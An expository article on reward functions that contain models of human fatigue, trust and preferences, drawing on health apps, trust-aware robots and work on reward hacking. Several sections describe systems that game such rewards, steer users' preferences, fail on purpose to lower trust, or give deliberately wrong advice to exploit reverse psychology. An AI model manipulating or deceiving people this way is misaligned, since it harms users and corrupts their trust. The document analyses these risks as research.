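# Reward functions that contain models of human psychology

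## What it means to put a model of a person into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a *reward function* or fits one to data. The function assigns a number to each outcome, and training or planning then searches for the behaviour with the highest total. A warehouse robot might earn a point for each item it brings to a human packer and lose a fraction of a point for each second it takes. That score doesn't depend on whether the packer finishes the shift exhausted or wants to work with the robot again the next day.

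Most reward functions are task-only in this way. Some designers, though, add a *human model*, meaning a formula or program that predicts how a person's state or behaviour will change. Such models exist for how quickly people tire of phone messages, how trust in a machine rises and falls, how people misjudge risks and how their tastes shift with what they watch. They appear in robots, health apps, recommender systems and the training of language models. It is hard to decide how realistic the model should be, because a system can exploit the errors in a crude model, but making the model accurate gives the system the information it would need to change the person.

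### Rewards, policies and hidden states

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that deal with people, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each decision time, the system observes a *state* (such as where a patient is and how far she has walked today), picks an *action* (such as sending a message), and receives a reward. The state then changes. A *policy* is the system's rule for choosing an action in each state.

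If today's action does not affect tomorrow's state, the system can choose whichever action gives the highest immediate reward. This is called a contextual bandit problem. If today's action does affect tomorrow's state, the system has to plan by comparing sequences of actions by their total reward. Planners usually apply a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that shrinks rewards more the further they are in the future. A γ of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten steps. Gazi and colleagues point out that a health app that makes many decisions about the same person is unlikely to face a bandit problem. The app also cannot observe everything that matters about that person. A sequential decision problem in which part of the state, such as fatigue or trust, is hidden is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

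The simplest human model is an update rule, h' = f(h, action), where h is the system's estimate of the person's current state and h' is its estimate of the next state, after the system acts. *Synergy Over Spiral* (2025), which simulates a person and a robot picking warehouse orders together, has two such rules, one for fatigue and one for trust. The change in fatigue depends on what both the person and the robot do. High effort adds more fatigue than normal effort, an unhelpful robot adds more through extra walking, and a helpful robot reduces it slightly. Trust stays between 0 and 1, rising after a successful interaction and falling after a failed one.

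A designer who has an estimate of h can also score it:

R = R_task + λ·R_human

R_task is the *task reward*, which depends only on how the task went. R_human is the *human-state term*, which the designer computes from h, and λ sets its weight relative to R_task. In the warehouse, λ would determine how many delivered items offset one unit of the packer's fatigue. If λ is zero, fatigue doesn't count toward the reward, and if λ is very high, the robot does best by leaving the packer idle.

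### Three places for a human model

A model of a person can help predict what people will do, form part of the reward itself, or help interpret the feedback from which a system learns its reward.

When a robot uses a model of a person only to predict behaviour, its reward still covers only the task. For example, a self-driving car rewarded only for speed and safety still needs to predict whether the driver in the next lane will give way. *Dynamically Switching Human Prediction Models for Efficient Planning* (Sripathy, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) describes a range of models for such predictions. The simplest assumes that the driver will carry on as before. A more complex one assumes that the driver will act optimally and disregard the car, and a still more complex one accounts for the car's influence on the driver. The planning problem in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment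 in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists the reward R and the human behaviour model H separately. H assumes only that people follow the robot's recommendation with a probability equal to their current trust in it.

Such assumptions can be badly wrong. *AssistanceZero* (2025) compares eight human models for an assistant that helps people build houses in a video game. The models that assumed near-optimal builders predicted people's actions poorly and built faster than the human subjects. Models fitted to recordings of real play predicted well but built too slowly. Adding planning to these models brought their speed close to that of people.

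When a model of a person is part of the reward, the system is rewarded or penalized directly for the person's estimated state. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) studies machines that vary how much information they show their users. Its total reward combines a trust term and a workload term, with a weight ζ setting the balance between them. The workload term falls as the user takes longer to respond.

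When nobody has written the reward by hand, it matters how feedback is interpreted. *RLHS* (2025) divides learning from human feedback into three steps: people give feedback on samples of behaviour, a program fits a reward function to that feedback, and training looks for a policy that maximises the fitted reward. The second step always includes a model of the people giving feedback, even if nobody thinks of it as one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the Bradley–Terry model as the standard choice for language models. It assumes that people are more likely to choose the better of two answers when the gap in reward between them is bigger.

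People can make the same choice for different reasons. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) imagine a woman who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her AI assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Evaluators can also be wrong about what they have seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) discusses a case in which an evaluator approved of a robot hand that seemed to have grasped a ball but was only in front of it. The paper proposes modeling what the evaluator believed, so that the approval counts towards grasping and not towards the misleading pose.

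### Why add the person at all

One reason to include a model of the person in the reward is that a task-only score with a short horizon misses delayed effects. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes an app that suggests short bouts of activity. The app's first study, of 37 sedentary adults over 42 days, found strong evidence that suggestions had less effect on subsequent activity the longer a person had been taking part. This weakening response to a repeated stimulus is called *habituation*. Another reason is that some psychological states matter for their own sake. A user whom the app has made anxious is worse off even if her step count doesn't fall.

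If fatigue matters only because it reduces later exercise, the designer should weight it by the amount of exercise lost, which can in principle be estimated from data. If comfort matters in itself, the designer has to make a value judgement to set λ, because exercise data can't determine it.

Treating a means as an end can lead to a bad policy, as Marklund and colleagues show with a three-state system. The system spends most of its time in an ordinary state with reward 0. To reach a state with a large reward M, it must pass through an intermediate state with reward −1, and afterward it returns to a long wait in the ordinary state. Suppose the designer, knowing that the intermediate state leads to the large reward, assigns it a reward of M/20. If M is large and the waits are long enough, the policy that maximizes the designer's reward enters the intermediate state and stays there forever.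 Its true reward is then −1 at every step, the lowest possible average. A bonus for trust carries the same risk wherever trust is only a means to getting the job done.

### Two reminders

An app might send exercise reminders to a person who habituates to them. A reminder today would add 6 minutes of exercise. A reminder tomorrow would add 10 minutes if the app sent none today, but only 2 if it did. A system that considers only the current day's exercise would send a reminder on both days, because each adds more exercise that day than sending nothing. The two reminders would add 8 minutes in total, 2 fewer than a single reminder tomorrow.

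The fix is to subtract from the value of today's reminder the minutes it takes away from tomorrow's, which is 10 − 2 = 8. Its net value is then 6 − 8 = −2, so the system waits. In the notation above, R_task is 6, R_human is −8 and λ is 1. Any penalty above 6 would have produced the same decision, but only a penalty of 8 gives the right decision when today's gain varies. If today were sunny and the reminder would bring 9 minutes, sending both reminders would yield 11 minutes and waiting would yield 10, but a penalty of 10 would block today's reminder. If today's reminder would bring 7.5 minutes, a penalty of 7 would allow it, and the total would be 9.5 minutes instead of the 10 from waiting.

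A planner that looks two days ahead needs no penalty in its reward, because its forecast already includes the lost 8 minutes. A designer can therefore put the same knowledge about habituation into either the prediction or the reward. With the correct penalty, a short-sighted system makes the same choices as a far-sighted one.

Liao and colleagues used this equivalence in the second version of HeartSteps, a 90-day trial for people with stage 1 hypertension. Five times a day the app decided whether to suggest some activity, and its reward was the logarithm of the steps taken in the next half hour. They approximated burden with a "dosage" X, which becomes 0.95X + 1 if the app has sent a message since the last decision and 0.95X if it has not. A single message therefore loses half its weight after 13 or 14 decisions, a little under three days, and constant messaging would push X towards 20. Every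 night the algorithm estimated, for each dosage, the discounted future reward after sending nothing and after sending a message. The first estimate minus the second, η, was the penalty for sending a message. The app was more likely to send a suggestion when the immediate gain was more likely to exceed η, but the probability of sending one always stayed between 0.1 and 0.8 so that the algorithm kept exploring. If η were zero, the algorithm would maximize only immediate reward, and Liao and colleagues warn that such algorithms may send too many messages. The designers of a toothbrushing app later wrote a penalty for messages directly into the reward.

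Dosage counts messages, so it is a weak measure of how a particular person feels about them. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations*, a review of health apps of this type for adolescents and young adults, found that studies rarely measured fatigue explicitly, although the young people the reviewers consulted called it a critical barrier to continued use. Asking users directly may add to the burden. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025), which uses a simulation built around HeartSteps, allows for the possibility that measuring itself lowers the next reward. A designer may well settle for data that takes no extra effort to collect, such as the number of messages a person dismisses.

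### Two ways to game the score

*Gaming* a reward means scoring well on it without achieving what the designer meant it to measure. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The law grew out of a 1975 remark about monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it.

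Wang and colleagues explain how this happens in machine learning. Early in training, high scores go along with real quality. Strong optimisation then pushes the system towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score no longer reliably reflects quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which optimising against an imperfect learned reward eventually lowered the score from a stronger reward model that served as the standard.

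A system can game a score that contains a human model in two ways. One is *exploiting model error*, where the model indicates a good state that the person is not in. For example, if the reminder app measures fatigue by counting dismissed messages, the system can send its reminder when the person is away from the phone. The message lapses before the person can dismiss it, so the count stays at zero. The person finds it in the evening and does the 6 minutes. The human model now rates the person as not fatigued and predicts 10 minutes from tomorrow's reminder, for a total of 16. But the person has had today's reminder and will do only 2 minutes tomorrow, so the real total is 8.

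A natural fix is to make the model also predict how the habit of dismissing notifications changes. People who get enough notifications may stop swiping them away. If the model correctly predicts this, a system that plans over months can use the prediction by sending messages in bulk, accepting the penalties for the first few weeks, and then messaging without penalty once the person no longer bothers to dismiss anything. This is *steering the person*, in which the system uses a correct model to change the person in ways that raise its score.

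*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows how a reward based on a person's preferences can favor changing those preferences. In its example, Bob at first rates exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but exposure turns him into a believer who rates further exposure at +100. If the reward at each step is Bob's rating at that time, the best-scoring policy over any horizon longer than two steps is to expose him from the start. Carroll and colleagues note that the same numbers can also describe influence that seems desirable. An exercise app, for example, is meant to change its users' habits. The mathematics alone may therefore not be enough to distinguish steering from help.

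Recent work on reward design offers some protection. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure to replace the usual trial and error. The designer asks why each objective matters until the fundamental ones emerge, finds measurable outcomes for them, and fits the weights by having someone compare hypothetical results. If a measure can be gamed, the paper advises using several, chosen so that satisfying all of them requires something close to the intended behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) repeatedly corrects a hand-written reward using human preferences between samples of behaviour. Extra measures would probably catch the message sent to an empty room. They are less promising against steering, because a person whose habits have changed may score well on every measure and may even prefer the result.

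Shortening the planning horizon addresses steering more directly, though Carroll and colleagues consider it an imperfect method that can create other incentives to influence people. The reminder system that plans one day ahead gets no extra reward for weakening a habit over several weeks. But it also sends both reminders, which yields 8 minutes instead of the possible 10.

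## A robot arm that plans around its user's trust

As with the reminder app, what a robot does now changes how the person working beside it responds later. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2020), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot arm that clears a table with a human partner. The arm could handle every object, but inexperienced participants stopped it from moving a wine glass because they were afraid the glass would break. The researchers therefore built a planner that estimates how much the partner trusts the arm and uses that estimate to choose the arm's actions. Their article extends their 2018 conference paper, *Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration*, by adding a robot that can fail.

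The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. At each step the arm reaches for one of the remaining objects, and the person either lets it continue or intervenes and picks the object up. The team then receives a reward:

| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

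The robot's reward is for the task, so it gets nothing for being trusted. The planner uses trust only to predict whether the person will intervene.

### From trust to interventions

Since the robot can't observe trust directly, the planning problem is a POMDP, which Chen and colleagues call the trust-POMDP. Its hidden state is a level of trust θ between 1 and 7. To learn how θ changes, they collected usable data from 222 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants watched videos of the arm and chose whether to intervene. After each object, they answered four questions, such as how much they could count on the robot to do its job, and the average answer was a noisy measurement of θ. The arm always succeeded in one round of data collection and often failed in the other.

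The fitted update rule is a linear-Gaussian one:

θ' ~ N(α_e·θ + β_e, σ_e)

Here e is the latest outcome, for example "the robot dropped the can" or "the person took the glass". The expected new trust is a linear function of the old trust, with a slope α_e and intercept β_e for each outcome, and σ_e sets the random spread around that line. Trust rose after successes, fell after failures, and stayed level or dipped slightly after interventions. Failures reduced trust more when it was high.

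Two sigmoid functions connect trust to behaviour. The sigmoid S(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

b = S(γ·θ + η)

P(person lets the robot continue) = S(b·r_success + (1 − b)·r_failure)

The quantity b is the person's belief that the robot will succeed with the object, and γ and η have separate fitted values for each object. If someone believes the arm has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass, the expected reward is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, and the person lets the arm continue with probability 86%. At a belief of 75%, the expected reward is zero and the probability of letting the arm continue is 50%. At a belief of 50%, that probability drops to 5%. The risk is much smaller with a bottle, where the expected reward can't fall below zero, so the probability can't fall below 50%.

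Oddly, the same formula also predicts that a person who is certain the arm will succeed with a bottle will still intervene more than a quarter of the time, because that person expects a reward of 1 and S(1) is 73%. The model is a crude account of human choice, although it does capture the fact that low trust matters most for fragile objects.

Adding trust improved the fit only slightly. Chen and colleagues compared their model with a trust-free version in which the belief b is a constant for each object. The trust model had a log-likelihood of −153.37 and the trust-free model −156.40, where a higher value means the model makes the observed choices more probable. But the trust model uses two coefficients per object to predict choices instead of one, which adds three parameters in total. Under the Akaike information criterion, a common rule of thumb, three extra parameters should raise the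 log-likelihood by at least 3, so the gain of 3.03 is barely enough. The researchers attribute the low scores of both models to large differences between people.

### Bottles first

In the experiments, the arm followed either the trust-POMDP policy or a "myopic" policy computed from the trust-free model. The arm always succeeded, so the team lost points whenever a participant intervened. Participants still filled in the trust questionnaire, but the robot had no access to their answers and estimated trust only from the model.

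The myopic robot started with the glass, then took the can and finally the bottles. The trust-POMDP robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. In an online experiment, 201 people worked with recorded videos of the arm. The 101 assigned to the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more reward than the 100 assigned to the myopic robot (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006), and they intervened 54% less often on the can and 31% less often on the glass. Another 20 people worked with the real arm, ten under each policy. The trust-POMDP group again earned significantly more reward (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). They never intervened on the can and intervened 71% less often on the glass.

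Average trust, however, developed similarly under the trust-POMDP and myopic policies. Chen and colleagues point out that early successes raised trust more than late ones, so when the myopic robot managed to move the glass at the start, the large boost made up for people interrupting it more often. The trust-POMDP robot's advantage therefore came from reaching for the glass when people were willing to let it.

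The myopic robot was also a weak baseline. If people's beliefs never change, the order of the objects barely affects the expected reward, and the planner puts the glass first only because a discount factor of 0.99 slightly favours early points. A fixed rule of taking the safest objects first would probably have done about as well as the trust-POMDP without estimating anyone's trust. The experiments did not include such a rule, so they are better evidence that the order matters than that a robot needs a model of trust to choose it.

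### Failing on purpose

The planner behaves differently when the robot is unreliable. Chen and colleagues computed a policy for an arm that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this arm try has an expected reward of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8, while intervening gives 0, so the team does better if the person steps in. The policy therefore reaches for the glass immediately, because people are most likely to intervene at the beginning, before they have come to trust the arm.

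The researchers then let the planner choose to fail on purpose with any object, and they cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. Under the new policy, the arm reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person intervenes, the robot infers that trust is already low and doesn't need to fail on purpose before it tries the glass. If the person lets it take the can, the robot infers that trust is high. It then fails on purpose with the bottles, so the person is likely to intervene when it reaches for the glass.

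With the reduced bottle reward, the robot loses much less by using this strategy. Failing with all three bottles gives up at most 0.9 points, which is worthwhile if it makes the person about 12 percentage points more likely to rescue the glass. At the original reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points.

Nobody tested this policy on people. The arm never failed in either experiment, and the deliberate failures occur only in calculations with the fitted model. A comparison with a robot that maximises trust instead of task reward also used only this model. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the task-maximising robot earned an average task reward of −1.36 and the trust-maximising robot −1.65 (p < 0.001). A policy optimised for task reward should earn more of it when the simulation uses the same model, so the result measures the size of the gap in that model but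 doesn't show whether real users would respond as predicted.

The trust-maximising robot also goes for the glass first, partly because the person will probably intervene and so won't see it fail, and partly because a failure loses less trust while trust is still low. The robot thus maintains trust by influencing which of its failures the person sees. Marklund and colleagues warned about rewarding a means as if it were an end, and this behaviour is a reason for caution about any bonus for gaining trust.

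### Calibration or deception?

Chen and colleagues describe the deliberate failures as calibrating trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes trust as well calibrated when people's judgements and their reliance on a system match what it can do in the conditions they meet. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) defines over-trust as trust that exceeds a system's capabilities, and lists deliberate violations of trust among five strategies for correcting the level of trust. Someone who over-trusts the arm would let it smash the glass. After watching it drop some bottles, the same person would rightly pick up the glass themselves. The arm also can't speak, so it can't warn them instead.

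But the arm is good at moving bottles, so dropping them gives the person a more accurate idea of the risk to the glass and a less accurate idea of how well the arm handles bottles. The model can't capture this second effect because it represents trust as a single number for the whole robot, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. They also assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them on purpose.

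The philosopher John Danaher's classification of robot deception supports the less favourable reading. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* reports that it includes "hidden state deception", in which a robot uses a misleading signal to conceal a capacity it has. An arm that drops a bottle it could have carried fits this description. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) explains that Danaher's framework treats this type as the most serious because a robot with concealed abilities can betray the person who relies on it. The paper's example is a robot that turns its painted eyes away while it goes on watching through a hidden camera. Dropping a bottle to save a glass is much milder, and closer to a case in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2022), a survey that asked whether a robot may play badly so that a child wins. The survey classes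 this as subtle deception and notes that researchers disagree about whether deception by robots undermines people or can benefit them.

Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, provide some evidence of how people react to a robot that performs badly on purpose. They asked ten people to keep a simulated pendulum upright with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, while the other unbalanced the pendulum at the start to make the person take over. With the second version, people were active for more of the time, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of it. On a seven-point scale, they rated their understanding of the two robots about equally (5.45 for the helpful one and 5.05 for the other, not a significant difference). Yet their agreement that the robot wanted to keep the pendulum upright was 5.60 for the helpful robot and only 3.45 for the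 other. Both robots had that goal, so participants misread the second one without feeling noticeably less sure that they understood it.

Unlike the table-clearing robot, that robot was also rewarded for keeping the person involved. Losey and Sadigh suggest that such behaviour could be useful in rehabilitation, where too much assistance is a common problem. In one of their simulations, a robot misled the simulated person about its aims by first pulling a table away from its goal, and this reduced the total costs of both the robot and the person.

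Another of their examples shows that the strategy depends on the person's trust. A robot and a person are setting a table, and each would prefer the other to carry the plates. The robot can carry two at a time but brings only one. A trusting person concludes that carrying plates must be a burden for the robot, brings the next two, and gets a reward of 2. Under one set of prior beliefs, a person who considers that the robot may be trying to mislead them isn't convinced, so the robot carries all the plates and the person gets a reward of 4.

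The table-clearing arm's deliberate failures probably have the same weakness. Chen and colleagues fitted their model to people who had no reason to think the robot was dropping things on purpose. A partner who found out might intervene more out of suspicion, or might ignore the robot's failures altogether. A spoken warning about the glass would still work if the partner knew exactly why the robot gave it, and this seems the most useful practical way to distinguish calibration from deception.

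### Asking for help and showing evidence

Later planners influence people's reliance on the robot more openly. *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a simulated robot that collects objects from grocery shelves and can ask its supervisor for help. The supervisor watches through camera feeds and can interrupt at any time to take over with a joystick. The reward is again for the task alone: 3 points if the robot collects an object by itself, 1 if it asks for help, 0 if the supervisor interrupts, and −4 if it fails.

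Trust is a hidden state with two values, high and low. The researchers estimated it from the behaviour of 33 students, without using their questionnaire answers. When obstacles blocked the direct path to an object, the robot succeeded in 75% of its attempts. In these cases, students with high trust let it go ahead 94% of the time, and those with low trust only 43%. Success earns 3 points and failure loses 4, so an uninterrupted attempt is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points on average. Allowing for interruptions, trying is worth about 1.18 points under high trust and 0.54 under low trust, while asking for help is always worth 1.

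Under the computed policy, the robot asks for help with hard objects unless it estimates that the probability of the user's trust being high is above about 0.73. Trying and asking have the same immediate value at almost exactly this probability, so a robot that looked only one step ahead would behave nearly the same way. The trust model seems to help much more by predicting interruptions than by letting the robot plan how to build trust.

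Mangalindan and colleagues tested the policy on 18 new participants, who each worked with the trust-aware robot and with one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). Participants also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot, with average questionnaire scores of 50.7 and 44.9 (p = 0.034). The reasons for these differences are less clear. In the fitted model, asking for help with a hard object has a 13% chance of turning low trust into high trust, but the standard error is 17 percentage points, so the effect may be zero. A third condition, in which the robot asked for help with every hard object, would have separated the benefit of asking from the benefit of estimating trust.

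*Human Trust-based Feedback Control* describes a system that corrects over-trust by giving people more information. Its reward weighs a trust term against a workload term. Participants search 15 buildings in a simulated military mission, choosing light or heavy armour for each with advice from a robot that is right 70% of the time. A search takes 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but light armour adds a 20-second penalty if there are gunmen inside. The trust term counts the seconds that people are likely to lose through their decisions at a given level of trust, and doesn't reward trust itself.

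The researchers fitted their model of trust and workload to data from 196 people, using agreement with the robot as the sign of trust and response time as the sign of workload. When the reward gives most of its weight to correct decisions, the system responds to very high trust by displaying thermal images from inside the building, so that people can check its advice. Unlike dropping a bottle, this reduces excessive trust by giving people accurate information. In validation studies with 100 and 97 people, the adaptive systems fell between constant low and constant high transparency on both decision quality and speed. They let the designer choose a compromise, but did not beat the best fixed setting on either measure.

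### Do the models carry over to other people and tasks?

The numbers in these models depend heavily on the setting. Mangalindan and colleagues estimated an 82% chance that a person starts with high trust. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a similar two-state model to 16 people supervising a delivery robot and estimated a 94% chance of starting with low trust. The paper suggests that its participants' higher age and the failures they saw during practice may explain the result. A robot that used one study's starting value in the other study's setting would begin with the wrong assumption about most people.

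The general direction of the changes is more dependable. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered online study in which people watched a robot pick up and place objects, then bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Successes restored the robot's perceived reliability after a failure, even without an apology or other attempt at repair. This agrees with the trust-POMDP's update rule and suggests that the effect of a deliberate failure would fade if the robot later succeeded. The study distinguishes between slips, freezing, and picking the wrong object or destination, while the trust-POMDP distinguishes failures only by the object involved.

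People's confidence in their own ability, as well as their trust in a machine, affects whether they rely on it. *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics* (Williams, Yuh and Jain, 2023) models the two together, using data from 340 people. The fitted model indicates that an older hypothesis, that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves, doesn't account for every combination of trust and self-confidence.

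Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, model trust, perceived risk and workload during automated driving. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with construction zones, reported all three states at intersections, and switched the automation on or off freely. Each state follows its own linear update rule. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation when trust or workload is above a personal threshold, or when perceived risk is below a personal threshold. With 12 parameters per driver, it reproduced more than 80% of the moment-to-moment reliance of 13 drivers. To test how well it predicted new behaviour, the researchers refitted it to the first half of each drive for the seven drivers it had fitted best, then tested it on the second half. Accuracy was above 80% for four of them, but 67%, 41% and 36% for the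 others. The model has no reward or planner yet, and a planner that relied on it would be wrong about some drivers most of the time.

A 2026 driving study does put a trust term into the planner's objective. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, consider a robot car that repeatedly merges into the lane of the same human driver. Drivers who learn that the car always gives way can stop letting it in. The planner therefore estimates how strongly the driver expects the car to yield, and minimises a cost of the form

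β·C_influence + (1 − β)·C_trust

subject to a strict limit on the cost of collisions and failed merges. C_trust is high when the driver is uncertain whether the car will yield, and C_influence is high when the driver is certain. "Trust" in this formula thus mainly means predictability. The researchers measured actual trust separately, with a questionnaire.

Thirty people in a driving simulator each went through 20 merges with three versions of the car: trust-only (β = 0), influence-only (β = 1), and adaptive, which switched between the two. The adaptive car switched to influence when fewer than three of its last five merges had succeeded, or when the driver seemed to expect it to yield. People exploited the trust-only car, gaining more ground in the lane as the merges went on. The adaptive car held them back about as well as the influence-only car did. On a seven-point scale, median trust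 was 5 for the trust-only car, 3 for the adaptive car, and 2 for the influence-only car.

The adaptive car's advantage over the influence-only car was statistically significant, but its median rating was below the midpoint of the scale. Unlike the partners clearing the table, who both benefit when the glass stays intact, the car and the driver compete for the same stretch of road, and the car does better when the driver can't predict what it will do next.

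## A reward bonus for gaining trust, meant to stop manipulation

A robot that gives advice can have a reason to lose someone's trust, as the table-clearing arm did when it dropped bottles so that its partner would rescue the glass. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot whose partner tends to do the opposite of what it recommends when trust is low. The best policy for the task was to give a distrustful partner bad advice on purpose, so that the partner would do the opposite. To stop this, the researchers added a bonus for gaining trust to the robot's reward. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, designed a second bonus with a limit on how much it can reduce the task reward. The researchers tested both bonuses only on simulated people.

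### The search mission

In the 2021 simulation, a robot and a person search 15 sites in a town. The robot enters each site first, scans it for threats, and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. Putting on the gear takes time, but going in without it risks injury. With the health and time costs that both papers use, the team's reward at each site is:

| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
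|---|---|---|
| Threat | −61 | −110 |
| No threat | −50 | −6 |

The danger at a site is the probability of a threat there, and it is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Gear is the better choice when the danger is above about 47%. The person starts the mission with a rough estimate of the danger, and an accurate robot gets a much better one from its scan.

The trust model comes from *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020). Trust follows a Beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, whose two parameters work as running totals of good experience (α) and bad experience (β). Expected trust is α/(α + β). If the robot's advice matches what is found at the site, α goes up by 10. If it doesn't, β goes up by 20. A person with α = 100 and β = 50 has an expected trust of 0.67, which one success raises to 0.69 and one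 failure lowers to 0.59. Each new experience changes trust less as the totals grow.

This part of the simulation is based on human data. Guo and Yang fitted the model to 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones, and it predicted their reported trust with a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most participants reacted more strongly to failures than to successes, which is why the simulation uses 20 for failures and 10 for successes. Four people reported almost no trust throughout, however well the drones did.

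In this model, trust in a robot that is right with probability r eventually settles at

10r / (10r + 20(1 − r))

Even a robot that knows the exact danger level at every site can't know whether a threat is there. If it always gives its best advice, that advice will match the outcome about 75% of the time, and trust will settle at 0.60.

### Ignoring the robot or doing the opposite

In both of the 2021 paper's models of behaviour, the person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. The rest of the time, they either ignore the robot and rely on the estimate from before the mission (the *disuse* model) or do the opposite of what it recommends (the *reverse-psychology* model). Under the disuse model, if the earlier estimate is 60%, a person who ignores the robot wears gear 60% of the time.

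At a site with a danger of 6%, going in with gear is worth −50.7 on average and going in without it is worth −12.2, so the honest advice is to leave the gear off. Under reverse psychology, a person whose trust is one third follows this advice a third of the time and puts the gear on the other two thirds, for an average of −37.9. If the robot recommends gear instead, the same person goes without it two thirds of the time and the average improves to −25.0, so the bad advice gains 12.8 points.

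The effect on trust makes this worse. There is a 94% chance that the site is empty, in which case the person sees that the advice was wrong and trusts the robot less. Under reverse psychology, this makes them easier to control. Someone with a trust of 0 always does the opposite of what the robot recommends, so the robot can direct them as precisely as someone with a trust of 1. Someone with a trust of 0.5 is the least useful partner because their choice is effectively random. A planner that looks ahead will move people away from 0.5 in whichever direction is easier, and because failures count double, that direction is often down. From α = β = 100, a success moves trust to 0.52 and a failure moves it to 0.45. The computed policy therefore starts giving bad advice to people whose trust is still slightly above 0.5.

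Under disuse, the same bad advice loses 12.8 points for a person whose trust is one third. When they ignore the robot, its advice makes no difference, and when they follow it, they wear gear they don't need. Honest advice is immediately better and also builds trust, which makes people more likely to follow the next recommendation. So a robot that assumes disuse never manipulates in the simulation.

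This good behaviour depends on the robot's confidence in its own scan. Guo and colleagues also tried a planner that treated the person's estimate of the danger as correct. It assigned a higher value to low trust than to high trust, because a person who distrusted the robot would make their own decisions, which would be better under that assumption.

There is little evidence that people behave as the reverse-psychology model assumes. Nail, Di Domenico and MacDonald (2013), in *Proposal of a Double Diamond Model of Social Response*, use the word "anticonformity" for deliberately doing the opposite of what someone suggests. One explanation they give is reactance, in which people try to restore a freedom they feel someone is threatening. In everyday language, reverse psychology is the tactic an influencer uses to exploit this reaction. Their example is a teacher who tells a bright but unmotivated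 pupil that he will always be in his sister's shadow, after which the pupil studies hard to prove him wrong. In these terms, the simulated person anticonforms and the robot uses reverse psychology. The 2021 paper cites a study co-written by Nail and MacDonald for its model, but that study is about the influencer's tactic and is not evidence of how often distrustful people do the opposite of what a robot advises.

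Another way to read the model is to treat trust as the person's estimate of how often the robot is right. Doing the opposite of what the robot recommends is then a sensible response if it is right less than half the time. The person and the robot could settle into a stable code in which "wear the gear" means "leave it off". The person's distrust would be accurate, and the team would do well as long as neither changed the code. Guo and colleagues warn that the person might eventually stop using the robot instead.

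### A bonus that fades during the mission

The 2021 remedy adds a term to the task reward R_m at each site k:

R(k) = R_m(k) + λ(k)·1(trust gain), with λ(k) = 80/(1 + e^(0.5k))

The expression 1(trust gain) equals 1 if the robot's advice matches the threat and 0 otherwise. The weight λ(k) falls from 30.2 at the first site to 9.5 at the fourth and 0.04 at the fifteenth. This is meant to make the robot build trust early and then concentrate on the task, and the early trust is supposed to give it a reason to stay honest.

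At the first site, the bonus is large enough to stop manipulation. When the danger is 6%, honest advice earns the bonus 94% of the time and bad advice earns it 6% of the time, so honest advice earns an average of 0.88 × 30.2 = 26.6 points more from the bonus. That outweighs the 12.8 points that bad advice gains from a person with a trust of one third. At the fourth site, the bonus favors honest advice by only 8.4 points. At the last site, the difference is 0.04 points and there are no later sites where trust could be useful, so the robot reverses its advice to anyone whose trust is below about 0.5.

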